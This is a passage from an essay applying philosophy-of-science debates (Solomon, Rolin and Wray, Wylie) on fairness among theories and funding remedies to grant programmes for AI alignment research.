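Solomon could accept the duty and still care how much work it gives each group. Suppose 90 scientists work on theory A and 10 on theory B, and each sends one objection a year to the other side. Each B supporter then has nine objections to answer, while every nine A supporters share one. The same rule takes 81 times as much of a B supporter's time as of an A supporter's. A funder that wants to keep B going could pay someone to write joint replies for B's supporters.

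Rolin and Wray also object that if scientists are unreliable judges of theories, as Solomon's account implies, the officials and advisers who award grants are likely to be just as unreliable. They find no evidence in the book for her confidence in these policy makers. Solomon could reply that officials have no data of their own to overrate. That removes one bias, but officials can still defer to a famous adviser or follow fashion.

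A better reply is to divide the decision among several funders who make different mistakes. But Solomon's case against the invisible hand applies here too, because a few funders who take advice from the same people won't balance one another's mistakes. This is a serious worry in alignment, where a small number of donors and evaluators control much of the grant money.

The smell case is awkward for Solomon, but also for the alternative that Rolin and Wray prefer, the "plain old fashioned empiricism" of funding any theory with some empirical success. Turin, Solomon and most smell researchers disagreed about whether the vibration theory had any real success, so a funder following this simpler rule would also have had to decide whether it did.

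Funders who can't observe how people think can look for a visible sign that tends to go with differences in thinking. Rolin and Wray suggest that gender or ethnic background may sometimes serve as such a sign, though neither guarantees that people think differently. In a research field, people's training and original discipline are probably better signs, given the evidence on geologists and psychologists.

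### Fairness to theories and fairness to people

Wylie returned to Solomon's book in a 2008 symposium paper, which discusses Solomon's conditions under the name "epistemic fairness". Solomon wants a community to treat its theories fairly.

A field could meet Solomon's conditions and still shut people out. For example, two theories could have equal influences behind them, yet be studied only by graduates of the same five universities. The field would still meet the conditions, because they only concern how existing theories compare. But someone who never had a chance to join the field might have thought of a third theory.

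Wylie's 2006 introduction helps explain why this matters for knowledge as well as justice. Disagreement improves a community's beliefs only if its members differ in relevant ways and social conditions let them raise objections and get a response. Wylie describes Miranda Fricker's example of women who had trouble explaining sexual harassment, even to themselves, before the concept was widely available. Nobody can count the influences for and against an idea until people have words for it.

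Solomon doubts that more discussion would solve this, because groups that deliberate together are prone to groupthink and can amplify their errors. She can still accept the point about exclusion, because a funder could bring in outsiders and let them work separately for a few years before asking them to convince anyone. In that arrangement, fairness to people would come before fairness to theories, since a theory can't receive a fair share of attention until someone has developed it.

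### Choosing a remedy by its cause

Solomon's blunt tool works only if scientists respond to whatever the funder adds. Those who care little for prizes won't change theories to win one, and a conference won't help those who already know the evidence but lack the means to change.

The earlier example of ten researchers shows how much the diagnosis can matter. In one case, all ten stay on theory A because they think theory B's ceiling is 0.1, when it is actually 0.4. If a funder doubles the rewards on B, one person moves, because they now expect 0.067 there instead of 0.05 on A. A second would expect 0.05 on B and 0.055 on A, so no one else moves. The field's chance of success rises from 0.50 to 0.62. If the funder instead holds a conference that convinces everyone of B's real ceiling, three people move without extra rewards, and the chance rises to 0.71.

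Now suppose all ten know B's ceiling, but moving to B halves the credit they can expect. One person moves anyway. The conference has no effect, since people already know what they would learn there. Doubling the rewards on B makes up for the lost credit, and two more people join her.

| Likely cause of the imbalance | Remedy | What may happen if the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the neglected theory earns too little credit | Prizes, secure jobs, longer grants | People who believe in the popular theory stay where they are, or take the money and rename their existing work |
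| Most researchers had similar training | Recruit from other disciplines and places | Newcomers soon move to whichever theory offers the best careers |
| Researchers haven't seen the evidence | Conferences, exchanges between laboratories, shared data | People find the results interesting and go back to the work that pays them |
| The same few reviewers decide everything | Separate panels, limited terms for reviewers | Money goes to projects that the old reviewers were right to reject |

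Renamed work is the failure a funder is most likely to miss, because the funder's records will show a growing number of projects on the neglected theory. The funder could read a sample of the papers to see whether the researchers are testing the theory's claims or just mentioning them in the introduction.

It makes sense to start with the remedies that are cheaper and easier to reverse, because even a failed remedy can help show what the problem is. A conference, for example, costs far less than a new institute. If researchers leave it saying that theory B deserves more people but none of them moves, lack of evidence wasn't the main problem, and the funder should look at jobs and grants next. If their low opinion of B hasn't changed, the funder should consider whether they are right.

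Grants meant to redirect established scientists will usually be expensive, because Myers found that money did little to change their topics. The same money should have more effect if it goes to students, or to people whose earlier work is close to the neglected theory. If a theory lacks the critical mass to produce anything, one large grant to a laboratory may do more than ten small ones to individuals, for the reason Kitcher gave in discussing directors who take their students with them.

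### Two funding programmes in alignment

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million from governments, companies and charities. The project offered grants of up to £1 million and access to computing power, and aimed to attract researchers from fields such as economics, cognitive science and theoretical computer science. In February 2026 the British government announced that the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and that the first grants had gone to about 60 projects in eight countries.

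The programme makes sense if the problem is too little variety in researchers' training. It avoids a mistake Refine's organiser described, which was advertising mainly to people already close to the field. But a cognitive scientist who wins a grant still has to impress a department that hires and promotes people for work in cognitive science. If career incentives keep people out of alignment, many of these researchers will leave when the money ends.

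It is too early to tell whether the programme has widened the field, because its sixty projects are in their first year. Counting disciplines wouldn't settle the question, since economists and computer scientists might all end up working on evaluations. It would be more informative to record which agenda each grant-holder thought most promising before applying, then check two years after the grant ends who is still in the field and whether anyone is working on an approach that had no researchers in 2025.

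In February 2025, Coefficient Giving offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 listed areas and asked applicants to begin with a statement of no more than 300 words. A short first application makes it easier for an outsider to apply, and people can see from the list that money is available beyond the most popular agendas. But a list also steers people towards approaches that the funder's staff already know about. Coefficient's totals for that year don't show how much went to areas that previously had few researchers.

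Both programmes rely on experts to choose among proposals, so Rolin and Wray's question about who corrects the policy makers applies to both programmes. A funder could check the experts' choices inexpensively by awarding a tenth of the money by lottery among proposals that pass a basic test of quality. The British Academy has used such a lottery for its small research grants since 2022. If projects chosen by lottery did about as well as those the experts preferred, and covered more agendas, the experts' preferences would have been narrowing the field without improving it. If the lottery projects did much worse, the funder would have good reason to trust its reviewers with the rest of the money.
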